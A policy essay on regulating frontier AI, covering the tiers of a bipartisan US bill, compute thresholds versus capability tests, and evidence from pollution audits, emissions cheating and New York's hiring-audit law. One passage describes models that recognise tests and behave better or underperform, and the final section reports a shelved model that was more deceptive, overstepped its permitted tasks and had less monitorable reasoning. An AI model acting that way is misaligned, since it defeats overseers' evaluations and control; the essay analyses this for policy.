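| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model above 10^26 FLOP | Publish a report with each new or substantially modified model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an independent auditor every year; report regularly on catastrophic risks from internal use |
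| Very large | Also has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Hire a licensed verifier, which must report at least every six months |

Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, defended the tiers by saying that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

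The auditor in the middle tier checks whether a company has followed its own framework, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass easily. In the top-tier assessment, the verifier must judge whether the framework, the company's governance and its safeguards are good enough. If they are not, the verifier recommends corrections, and the company has 14 days to describe what it has done or will do about them. The verifier then gives an opinion on whether that response is adequate, and the company must pass this opinion on to the Department of Commerce.

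The bill defines "good enough" as reducing risk until a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Suppose that a model would bring $5 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of contributing to a $100 billion disaster. The expected loss is:

0.01 × $100 billion = $1 billion

A verifier who only compared these figures would approve the model. Many people would refuse a 1% chance of a disaster that size, especially if the developer's customers got the benefits and everybody else bore the losses. Federal officials could set stricter minimum requirements for assessments, and each verifier would need its methods approved before getting a licence, but somebody would still have to estimate the probability of disaster.

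A developer that broke the reporting, audit or assessment rules could pay up to $1 million for each day of the violation. However, the section on verifiers has no specific penalty for a company that describes its plans on time but then fails to make the recommended corrections. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use only after finding that the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. This power would cover frontier developers of every size because it depends on the danger from a particular model.

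The bill therefore mixes approaches. The compute threshold is a capability trigger, the upper tiers depend on features of the company, and most of the duties concern governance. The bill also has the definition problem that Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted to avoid. Developers must report on any model with a "substantial modification", and officials would have 180 days to write criteria for what counts as one. The regular reports on internal use are closer to what the paper recommends, since they don't depend on the release of a new model.

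The bill is pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Bills still pending when the new Congress meets in January will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

Democrats won November's elections and will control both chambers of the next Congress. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects differing state laws to remain but thinks the result could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight. Any bill would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that this requirement favours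 a light-touch law because the administration opposes heavy regulation.

### Small companies and labs that sell nothing

Three hypothetical examples show which developers the different triggers would miss. The first is an established company that has $20 billion in annual revenue and spends $15 billion a year on AI. The second is a research lab that has no revenue and spends $2 billion a year. Both train models using more than 10^26 FLOP. The third is a start-up that has $30 million in revenue, spends $200 million a year, and has trained a model specialised in hacking using 10^25 FLOP.

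| Developer | Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger | California's full duties | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established company | Yes | Yes | Top tier |
| Research lab | Yes | No | Lowest tier |
| Start-up | No | No | No |

The research lab does not face the full duties in California because it sells nothing. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would not have to write a safety framework or report regularly on its internal use of AI, even if it used a very powerful model to build a better one. That seems like a design mistake, since the lab has chosen to develop such models and can afford to follow the rules. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger handles this case better because research spending is a better indicator of what a company is building than sales are.

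None of the triggers applies to the start-up. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that an entity-based law may be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and they say they have no very good answer. If only a manageable number of firms built such models, another entity-based law might cover them. If there were too many, the government could restrict who may possess powerful models, but this would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They are more confident about making hospitals, power grids and other infrastructure harder to attack, which Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend. Ball and Ramakrishnan maintain that the leading companies would still need their own rules, because the most advanced models would still pose distinctive risks.

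The FRONTIER Act would make this gap hard to close. Officials would review the thresholds at least every two years but could only raise them. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with a tenth of the compute, Congress would have to pass another law to cover those models. The AI Act is more flexible, because the European Commission can designate a model that falls below the Act's compute threshold. An American law could add a similar power to a company trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan allow that a cautiously drafted trigger for models that clearly show highly dangerous abilities might be reasonable. Such a trigger would give developers less reason to avoid testing if government scientists did some of the testing themselves.

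### What the company must then do

Ball and Ramakrishnan write that entity-based regulation "is not itself a worked out set of policies". They say they may disagree with each other about the details, and they describe a range of duties without endorsing any particular set. At the mild end, companies would disclose their riskiest activities and any dangerous abilities they found. In the middle, a company might have to appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or consult independent safety auditors before especially risky decisions. At the strict end, the government might supervise AI companies as it does nuclear power plants, with operating licences for each site and constant inspections.

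Two legislators could therefore both adopt the $1 billion trigger, but one might ask each company for an annual report while the other might ban each company from training a model without permission.

ARI makes the related complaint that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. This is a fair description of the American state laws. A developer in California must publish a framework and follow it, but the company decides how demanding the framework is. Even the outside evaluation that Illinois requires may not change that, because an evaluator can report a weakness without having the power to make the company fix it.

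The complaint is overstated for Europe, where the AI Office can challenge a company's thresholds as inadequate. The FRONTIER Act would go further than state laws by setting minimum requirements for safety frameworks and having verifiers judge whether the largest developers' safeguards are good enough. A company trigger lets lawmakers decide whom to regulate without measuring capability, but the verifiers would still have to measure it.

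## Whether capability can be measured well enough for law

Lawmakers who want a rule to depend on capability can estimate capability from training compute or have someone test the model. The EU, California and New York all start from compute. Tests are a closer measure of the dangers that worry legislators, but experts disagree about which tests to trust.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

Developers build a general-purpose model in stages. In the first stage, called pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Researchers measure its progress by a quantity called cross-entropy loss, which for a single token is:

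loss = −ln(p)

A language model's loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 1.39 if the model gave that token a probability of 25%, and 0.69 if it gave it 50%. Researchers found that the average loss falls so regularly as developers add compute and data that they can forecast it before training. They call these regularities scaling laws.

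In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) explains why predicting capability from the size of a training run suited regulators. Size helped predict a model's loss, which corresponds fairly well to useful ability, so an official who knew the size of a run could guess what sort of model it would produce and prepare. Caputo adds that these forecasts were never exact. Large runs are also hard to hide because they need scarce chips and a great deal of electricity. Only a few rich companies could afford one, so the rules would not affect users and small firms.

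Bommasani and colleagues compare possible triggers for regulation by when a developer can know each one's value, how hard that value is to measure and whether outsiders can check it.

| Quantity | When developers can know it | How settled the method is | How outsiders can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Fairly authoritative methods exist | With help from whoever runs or monitors the computing facilities |
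| Results of risk evaluations | Once the model exists | Experts still disagree about which to trust | By repeating the test |
| Impact on society | After release | Developers may lack the data, especially for open models | By monitoring the market |

Compute is the best measure on timing and method, but a compute figure is harder to check than a test score. Checking it requires records from a data centre, while an official who doubts a test score needs only access to the model and someone to rerun the test. Bommasani and colleagues think outside checks matter because companies decided for themselves whether an earlier New York AI rule covered them, and many did nothing.

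### More ability from the same training run

OpenAI's o1 and o1-mini, released in 2024, were the turning point for compute as a proxy. These were reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, and they solve harder problems when they can write more. Developers call the running of a finished model inference. It takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so for the 30-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, an answer of 500 tokens takes:

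2 × (3 × 10^10) × 500 = 3 × 10^13 FLOP

If the model writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning first, the compute rises to about 3 × 10^15 FLOP. A user who runs it this way 1,000 times and keeps the best result uses 3 × 10^18 FLOP, which is 100,000 times the compute of the short answer. The model's training compute stays at 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP in every case, well below the EU's threshold.

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) finds that the AI Act's threshold, the one in President Biden's order and Britain's looser benchmarks all leave out the compute used at inference. In Ansari's illustration, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might take only 10^24 in a model that reasons at length or samples many answers. The second model's training compute would be a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of California's.

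Customers can also make a model more capable by adding software known as scaffolding, which lets it use tools, keep notes and try again after a failure. Ansari argues that an agent's capability lies in this software as much as in the model. A customer can write scaffolding long after the developer has reported the model's compute.

Heavier post-training also makes training compute a less reliable measure of capability. Post-training is the training that follows pretraining, such as practice on mathematics problems with answers a computer can check. In early 2025, Caputo doubted that the Act's wording on cumulative training compute could cover the new reasoning models. The Commission's guidelines partly settled this a few months later by counting all of a provider's further training. But an operation used to practise mathematics may add more or less ability than one used to predict web pages,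 so two models with the same total can differ widely in capability.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is even harder to account for. Suppose the 30-billion-parameter model is trained on the outputs of the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, which took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train. If the law ignores the compute used to train the larger model, the smaller one stays below the threshold even though it has acquired much of the larger model's skill. If the law counts that compute, it could cover almost any small model trained on text from a large one, including many weak models. Bommasani and colleagues list this accounting problem among the faults of compute thresholds.

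Ansari cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on how a developer might get frontier abilities without crossing a threshold. Besides using a lot of compute for inference, the developer could fine-tune an existing smaller model, reuse parts of other models, or enlarge an existing model.

Better algorithms make compute a weaker proxy for capability, even when nobody is trying to avoid the threshold. If the compute needed for a given ability halves each year, an ability that took 10^25 FLOP in 2023 takes 1.25 × 10^24 in 2026. A threshold that stays at 10^25 would then no longer cover every model with that ability. Bommasani and colleagues add that models for text, images and sound need very different amounts of compute, and that compute is a poor guide to risk because it leaves out how widely people use a model.

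Caputo went further and suggested that pretraining might be reaching its limits. By one estimate, the world held about 300 trillion tokens of usable text, and leading models already seemed to use around 15 trillion. The case against the proxy holds even if larger training runs keep producing better models, because smaller runs can now produce dangerous ones by other means.

Ansari concludes that training compute does not determine capability at the frontier. This is a good reason not to treat a compute figure as a finding of danger, but a weaker reason to drop compute altogether, since a threshold is a useful filter as long as dangerous models are much more common above it than below it. Ansari accepts this and would keep thresholds as a "pre-screen".

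### How many models are above the line

The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) described a threshold meant for the most advanced models, which then came from "a handful of companies". Training a model at that level cost tens of millions of euros.

Published counts of models above 10^25 FLOP conflict. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) reported 12 for April 2026, while the same website's *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) reported more than 30 a few weeks later. Both articles credited the research group Epoch AI. Developers are unlikely to have released 18 such models in a month, so the two articles probably used different counting methods. In April, Bertuzzi predicted in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that tens of models would cross the threshold in the following months, which fits the higher figure better.

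None of these figures is a count of models that the Commission has individually designated. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, subject to trade secret protection. A complete list would replace the outside estimates.

In January 2025, France asked for a new threshold by August, when the duties were due to begin, according to Bertuzzi and Comte (2025) in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*. By July, Germany had joined France in seeking a higher threshold to spare local firms. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. The Commission can change the threshold itself through a delegated act, without reopening the law.

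The European Commission has studied how to classify general-purpose AI models but has not changed the AI Act's compute threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. Its research arm published six reports on the models' capabilities, categories and risks in December 2025, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation*. An internal note from February 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities but postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). That order seems unfortunate, because better criteria would help the Commission judge models that the compute threshold misclassifies. In April the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, and it was unchanged in the law in force in July.

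The Act's preamble, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to adjust the figure. Better algorithms let companies reach a given dangerous ability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold, but more efficient hardware can be a reason to raise it, because cheaper computing lets more companies train ordinary models above 10^25 FLOP.

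Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so the figure should rise as those models grow. A legislator worried about a fixed danger, such as help with making a pathogen, would want the figure to fall, because a model that poses that danger is no less dangerous once newer models overtake it. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that systemic risk in the Act works less as a concrete threshold than as a proxy for how little anyone knows about these models. If so, no number can be quite right, because the law has not settled what the number should track.

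The Brussels think tank CERRE (2025) objects to using any single quantity. It sees the compute thresholds as a significant departure from the Act's original design, which was technology-neutral and focused on the context in which people use a system.

### When a test misses an ability

A direct test can produce a false negative, in which the model has a dangerous ability and the testers fail to bring it out. Bad luck is one cause. In the invented hospital example, the threshold was a 50% chance of at least one working attack in 50 attempts. A model exactly at that threshold succeeds in about 1.4% of attempts, since:

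1 − (1 − 0.0138)^50 ≈ 50%

If testers make 100 attempts, such a model has a 25% chance of failing every time and so appearing safe. To cut that chance to 5%, they need 217 attempts. At $200 per attempt, the test would cost $43,400, which a frontier developer can easily afford.

Money doesn't solve the problem of elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability. Suppose the testers use a plain prompt and no extra software, and the model succeeds in 0.5% of attempts. The gang's chance over 50 attempts would be 22%, well below the threshold. If someone later writes scaffolding that triples the success rate to 1.5%, the chance becomes 53% and the model crosses the threshold without further training. The testers could have repeated the original test thousands of times without discovering this. Researchers took a long time to notice how much GPT-3 gained from thinking step by step,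 which shows that such improvements can come well after release.

A successful attack in a fair test therefore proves more than a failed one. A regulator could allow for this with a safety margin. To leave room for a threefold improvement, it would require evidence that the model succeeds in less than about 0.46% of attempts. Getting that evidence would take roughly 650 failures in a row and cost about $130,000. But nobody can know how large the margin should be until someone has invented the technique it needs to allow for.

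### When a test overstates an ability

In a false positive, the model does well on the test but could not do the same harm outside it. A test network may have no security staff watching it, and the testers may have chosen programs that they know contain a flaw. Suppose the model has a 92% chance of producing a working attack in the laboratory. If the gang also has a 50% chance of finding a hospital that runs the vulnerable version, and a 20% chance of getting in unnoticed, its chance of success is:

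0.92 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 9.2%

An official who treated the laboratory score as the chance of a real attack would overestimate that chance tenfold. Epoch AI's review left it similarly unclear how much Mythos Preview had improved at finding flaws in practice. A model can also score high by recalling answers that were in its training data.

The gang might still overcome the remaining obstacles by buying a list of vulnerable hospitals or hiring someone who knows how to avoid detection, and a later model might be able to find the hospitals and avoid detection itself. If a law applied only after an attack on a real hospital had succeeded, it would come too late to prevent that attack. It would be better to test each step separately and report which ones the model makes easier.

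Some models can recognise that they are being tested. The test then understates a model's propensity to misbehave if the model behaves better than it does in ordinary use, and understates its capability if the model performs worse than it can. Running more tests of the same kind doesn't help, because the model may recognise them all. Testers can make their tests look more like ordinary work, or compare the results with records of how people use the model, though most such records exist only after release. A regulator therefore has less reason to rely on good behaviour under test than on a demonstrated ability, although recognition alone doesn't prove that a score is wrong.

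Bommasani and colleagues consider tests of risk promising as legal triggers because they measure what legislators care about, but leave open which tests are trustworthy enough. They see possible bases for agreement in the American and British government institutes that test models before release, and in the thresholds in the industry's own safety frameworks. The European AI Office has held a workshop on how qualified and independent outside evaluators must be, which the European Commission describes in *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Those questions need answers before a test result can decide a contested case, because a company that loses sales will challenge the evaluator as well as the test.

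### Accuracy also depends on choices

*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, a legal and technical analysis from April 2026, argues that measuring even ordinary performance, such as accuracy, involves four choices that are partly technical and partly about values. Its main example is software that looks for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in pictures of moles.

A developer must first choose a metric. As with the benefit-fraud tools, accuracy alone can mislead. If 200 people in a group of 100,000 have melanoma, a program that always answers "no melanoma" is right 99.8% of the time, the accuracy one real app advertised. The problem is visible in two other metrics, recall (the share of melanomas that the software finds) and precision (the share of its alarms that are correct). The table compares this program with two invented tools.

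| | Melanomas found | False alarms | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "no" | 0 | 0 | 99.8% | 0% | None, as it raises no alarms |
| Cautious tool | 190 | 1,900 | 98.1% | 95% | 9% |
| Selective tool | 120 | 80 | 99.8% | 60% | 60% |

The developer must then decide how to balance the metrics. A common method combines precision and recall into a single number, the F1 score:

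F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The selective tool misses 80 cancers and the cautious one misses 10, yet the selective tool has the higher combined score, 0.60 against 0.17. An alternative is to weight the errors directly. If a missed melanoma is U times as bad as a false alarm, the cautious tool's errors add up to 1,900 + 10U and the selective tool's to 80 + 80U, so the cautious tool is better when U is above 26. According to the analysis, some ethicists refuse to trade a patient's death against a health service's efficiency at all. A single published score would hide this disagreement, so the analysis favours separate figures for each metric.

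The third choice is which pictures to test the software on. They should resemble the pictures it will be used on, but a developer who balances them by sex and by ethnicity separately may still have very few of black women. Suppose the test includes 20 melanomas on dark skin and the software finds 19. Its measured recall is 95%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 75% to almost 100%. If pictures of the same patient are in both the training set and the test set, the score may also overstate how well the software will do with new patients.

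Finally, the developer must decide what score is good enough. A tool that replaces a yearly check by a dermatologist should do better than the dermatologist, although it is unclear whether that means an average dermatologist or the best one. A tool that only helps a family doctor decide whom to refer might be useful with a lower score.

Article 15 of the AI Act leaves these choices to providers, who must justify their metrics in the technical documentation. According to the analysis, the planned European standard on accuracy will probably prescribe a procedure and leave the hard judgements to providers and, ultimately, to enforcement authorities. The analysis concludes that a uniform threshold cannot work across so many uses.

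That conclusion is persuasive for accuracy. A test for dangerous capability involves the same choices, but some are easier. In the hospital example, someone had to choose a metric, decide whether finding flaws matters as much as exploiting them, pick the programs to test and set the line at 50%. Hardly anyone would call a gang's success a benefit, so there is less to dispute about whether a higher or lower score is better, and there is only one task to define. The choice of programs and the 50% line remain as open to argument as the equivalent choices for melanoma.

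### A crude filter and its corrections

Compute thresholds are easiest to defend in a limited role. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that no law should use compute alone, but that it may work well as an easy first filter to find developers who deserve a closer look. Regulators can then correct the filter's mistakes with methods that are more reliable but take more work. They point to the AI Act's Annex XIII, which lets the Commission consider other evidence, and argue that a law should allow officials to replace the metric as well as the threshold.

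Officials need the filter to decide where to start because they cannot examine everything. When the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026, its evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

An example with invented numbers shows what a filter can do. Suppose there are 200 general-purpose models and a perfect test would find 20 of them dangerous.

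| Training compute (FLOP) | Models | Dangerous models |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^25 | 140 | 2 |
| 10^25 to 3 × 10^25 | 30 | 3 |
| 3 × 10^25 to 10^26 | 18 | 6 |
| Above 10^26 | 12 | 9 |

If officials picked 60 models at random, they would find about six of the dangerous ones. A threshold of 10^25 also selects 60 models, but it catches 18 of the 20. Raising the threshold reduces needless coverage and misses more dangerous models:

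| Threshold (FLOP) | Models covered | Covered needlessly | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 60 | 42 | 2 |
| 3 × 10^25 | 30 | 15 | 5 |
| 10^26 | 12 | 3 | 11 |

Suppose each assessment costs €2 million and always prevents the harm. Raising the threshold from 10^25 to 3 × 10^25 saves €60 million by avoiding 30 assessments, but misses three additional dangerous models. That is worthwhile only if the expected harm from each missed model is below €20 million. Raising it again to 10^26 saves another €36 million but misses six more, which is worthwhile only if the expected harm from each of those is below €6 million.

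If a missed model has a 2% chance of causing €500 million of damage, its expected harm is €10 million, and the legislator should choose the middle threshold. If the chance is 5%, the expected harm is €25 million, and the threshold should stay at 10^25. The right threshold therefore depends on the number of models and on an estimate of harm that nobody can make with much confidence. France and Germany's complaint about burdens leaves out the expected harm from missed models.

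Rebuttal and designation can improve the result. Suppose the law uses the middle threshold, ten of the 15 harmless models are exempted through rebuttal, and officials designate three of the five dangerous models that the threshold missed. The law then covers 23 models, five of them harmless, and misses two dangerous ones. The lowest threshold misses just as many dangerous models but covers far more harmless ones. Officials can also consider abilities that compute doesn't measure when they designate models. The European Commission has said that autonomy and tool use can be decisive when it designates the models behind AI agents.

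Two features of the AI Act make such a good result less likely. A provider's rebuttal concerns whether its model is among the most advanced, so an advanced but harmless model would stay covered. Officials also can't designate a model below the threshold until someone notices it. A company above the threshold knows it is covered and has a strong reason to collect evidence for a rebuttal, while a company below it has no duty to notify anyone and little reason to publish results that might bring it under the heavier rules. Officials will therefore find it easier to release a harmless model from the rules than to discover a dangerous one, which is a reason to set the first threshold lower than the costs of assessment alone would suggest.

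## Whether governance duties change what companies do

A trigger determines only which companies a law covers. The case for governance-based regulation also assumes that companies with a duty to plan, keep records and accept audits will behave differently from companies without one. Most such duties in AI are too new for anyone to have measured their effect. Some factories have had similar duties since the 1990s, and researchers have compared them with factories that did not.

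### Pollution plans in fourteen states

During the 1990s, 14 American states began requiring factories to review their use of toxic chemicals and plan reductions. Massachusetts does not require factories to follow their plans, so a sceptic would expect such laws to produce plans but little actual reduction.

Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, tested this with data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants. She compared the change in toxic releases at plants that had to plan with the change at plants that did not, so the result does not depend on which states had dirtier factories to begin with. Releases fell further at the plants that had to plan. Those plants were also more likely to reduce pollution at its source, by changing a process so that it used or created less of a chemical. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector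 Environmental Performance*, report from an earlier presentation of her work that these plants cut toxic chemicals by nearly 60,000 pounds (27 tonnes) more than comparable plants.

The likely explanation is that looking for improvements takes managers' time, so they may never look unless someone makes them. Once they find a change that cuts pollution and saves money, they have a reason to make it. *The Impact of Pollution Prevention* (2015) estimates that the average project to reduce pollution at its source cuts releases of the targeted chemical by 9% to 16%.

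Bennear's comparison is good evidence, but it is not an experiment, and a state that passes a planning law may also inspect its factories more often. The plants also reported their own releases, and a plant can lower its reported figure without lowering its pollution. *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, a study of the same kind of state programme, found that plants responded to fees and to penalties for not reporting, but only for chemicals that regulators could easily monitor.

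Other programmes did less well. Coglianese and Nash describe a survey of 3,200 factories, some of which had adopted an environmental management system because their customers demanded one. Managers of those factories reported more progress on energy use, recycling and spills than managers of factories without a system, but the two groups did not differ significantly on other measures. About 300 metal-finishing firms joined a voluntary federal programme that began in 1998. They could show less pollution than in 1992, but many of the improvements came before the programme started. Boston's Charles River became much cleaner after the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set a public goal for it, but the researchers who studied this gave much of the credit to the inspections and enforcement that came with the goal.

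The EPA also ran a flagship voluntary scheme called Performance Track. The agency could never show that members had better environmental results than non-members, according to a review on the legal website Jotwell of Coglianese and Nash's later work. Members differed mainly in placing more value on outreach and on cooperation with the government. Signing a voluntary AI code may likewise be a better sign that a company likes working with officials than that it is safe.

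Coglianese and Nash summarise discussions among scholars and officials, many of whom doubted that planning alone could bring about changes that need large investments. An AI developer with a duty to assess risks may therefore fix problems when doing so costs little, for instance by closing the accounts of users who keep asking for attack code. It has much less reason to fix a problem if doing so would delay a profitable release.

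### Auditors in Gujarat

Outside audits should make it harder for a company to ignore what it finds. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that tested this with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in India.

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly audit. The auditor visits three times a year, measures the pollution and sends a report to the factory and the regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. The safeguards were strict on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. Yet auditors and factories told researchers that a report could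 cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. This was less than the cost of taking the readings, so some auditors had probably not taken them.

The experiment covered 473 factories. For a random half of them, the researchers changed the system in four ways:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
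- A technical agency repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning the factory.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the agency's.

In the other factories, which carried on as before, 29% of audits gave a reading below the legal limit when the true level was above it. Many of these false passes were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than a suspiciously good result. In the reformed group, false passes fell by 23 percentage points, to about 6%. Some auditors worked in both groups at the same time and reported more truthfully in the reformed one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people.

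Average pollution from factories in the reformed group then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely readings vary. The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts. They had the most to fear from an honest auditor, because Gujarat's regulator reserves its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They have some separate evidence that paying for accuracy helped. They also warn that the result may not apply to other industries or countries.

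The repeat readings show how a regulator can deter false reports without checking all of them. If an auditor falsifies n readings and the agency repeats 20% at random, the chance that it repeats at least one false reading is:

1 − 0.8^n

With ten false readings, the chance of catching at least one is 89%. But an AI developer might file only two model reports a year. If both were false, the chance would be 1 − 0.8^2, or 36%. An AI regulator would therefore have to recheck a much larger share of the reports it receives.

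### Engines that passed the test

Instead of relying on audits, the government could measure the harmful output directly. In *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Nash describe two cases in which American regulators did this and manufacturers cheated.

In the 1990s, heavy diesel engines had to pass an emissions test at particular speeds and loads. Manufacturers programmed the engines to run cleanly under those conditions. After enough time on the open road, the engines switched to a mode that saved fuel and polluted more. The trucks emitted more than a million extra tons of nitrogen oxides, which may have contributed to over 4,100 early deaths. The EPA sued in 1998, and the manufacturers agreed to pay $83 million, the agency's largest settlement up to then. That is less than $83 for each extra ton, or about $20,000 for each of those deaths.

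Volkswagen later cheated in much the same way for nearly seven years. Its diesel cars met the emissions limit in the laboratory but emitted more than 40 times the limit on the road. The company faced a $14.7 billion judgment. Coglianese and Nash argue that the EPA could have anticipated the scandal, because the truck makers had already shown how to cheat.

These cases show that companies evade tests too, which weakens any argument for replacing governance duties with tests on the ground that companies evade the duties. In both scandals, regulators relied on laboratory results without checking often enough what engines did on the road. An AI regulator could make the same mistake if it tested a model before release and never checked how the model behaved for customers.

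### New York's hiring audits

New York City has the longest record of an audit duty specific to AI. Its Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Employers that use such software to screen applicants must hire an independent auditor every year, publish the audit and tell applicants about the software.

The audit compares how the software treats people of different sexes and races. Suppose that it selects 50 of every 100 men and 35 of every 100 women. The impact ratio for women is:

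35 / 50 = 0.7

Under a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a ratio of 0.7 complies by publishing the figure, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

*Null Compliance* (2024) covers the first few months. In the autumn of 2023, a group of 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined applicant might. The researchers checked what the students found and confirmed that 18 employers had published audits and 13 had published notices to applicants, with only 11 publishing both.

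The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, which covers software only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use the same software and only one would need an audit, depending on how each described its hiring process. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law or was never covered.

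The audits published under Local Law 144 probably make hiring software look fairer than it is, because employers with bad results had the most reason to hide them. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. But in interviews for a companion study, people who carry out such audits said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Some also had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. A low ratio could help an applicant sue an employer for discrimination, while the fine for breaking the law was at most $1,500 a day for each violation.

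The city did little to correct this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists poor complaint handling and inaccurate compliance reviews among the reasons. The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, according to *Local Law 144 statistics*. The department has since promised to enforce the law more actively.

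A rough calculation shows how little an employer had to fear. One violation that lasts all year could cost up to $547,500. If the department notices one violation in 17, the expected cost is:

$547,500 / 17 ≈ $32,000

Even this is too high for most employers, because the department can't notice anything until it looks at a company, and under the law it relied on complaints to start looking. Applicants who don't know that software rejected them have no reason to complain.

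The law did change what some companies do. It created a market for audits, and one employer told the researchers that it had stopped using such software for jobs in New York. But nobody can tell whether the law has reduced discrimination, because nobody knows which employers it covers. The AI Act also lets providers exempt their own systems from the high-risk duties, but it requires them to register those systems, so the authorities will at least know which companies to question.

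### Developers' own safety frameworks

The leading AI developers began writing safety frameworks before any law required them. The companies set the rules, judged whether they had followed them and could change them at any time.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause even if its competitors continued. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that critics cited the decision in a November statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". A respectable argument for the change is that if one company stops and the others don't, the most advanced models will come from companies that were less willing to stop. Amodei has since called for legal limits that would apply to everyone. But a company's promise to pause matters mainly when keeping it would hurt its business, and Anthropic could withdraw its promise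 before then without a regulator's agreement.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that internal rules can change what a company does. OpenAI planned to release the model in October 2026 but shelved it because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026), the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its permitted tasks. OpenAI gave up a release in a very competitive market, though it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

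It is hard to know how much the framework influenced OpenAI's decision. OpenAI made the decision about two months after its agents' attack on Hugging Face became public, and after the European Commission gained the power to fine it. A company in that position might have held back a deceptive model even without a framework. A similar decision by a developer without that pressure would be stronger evidence that frameworks change what companies do.

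OpenAI had also been more lenient with an earlier model. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that OpenAI itself reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. OpenAI released the model anyway, relying mainly on its good behaviour, and said it would not accept any further loss of monitorability. Both decisions may have been right, but OpenAI chose the standard in each case, and another company could have chosen a different one and still claimed to be following its framework.

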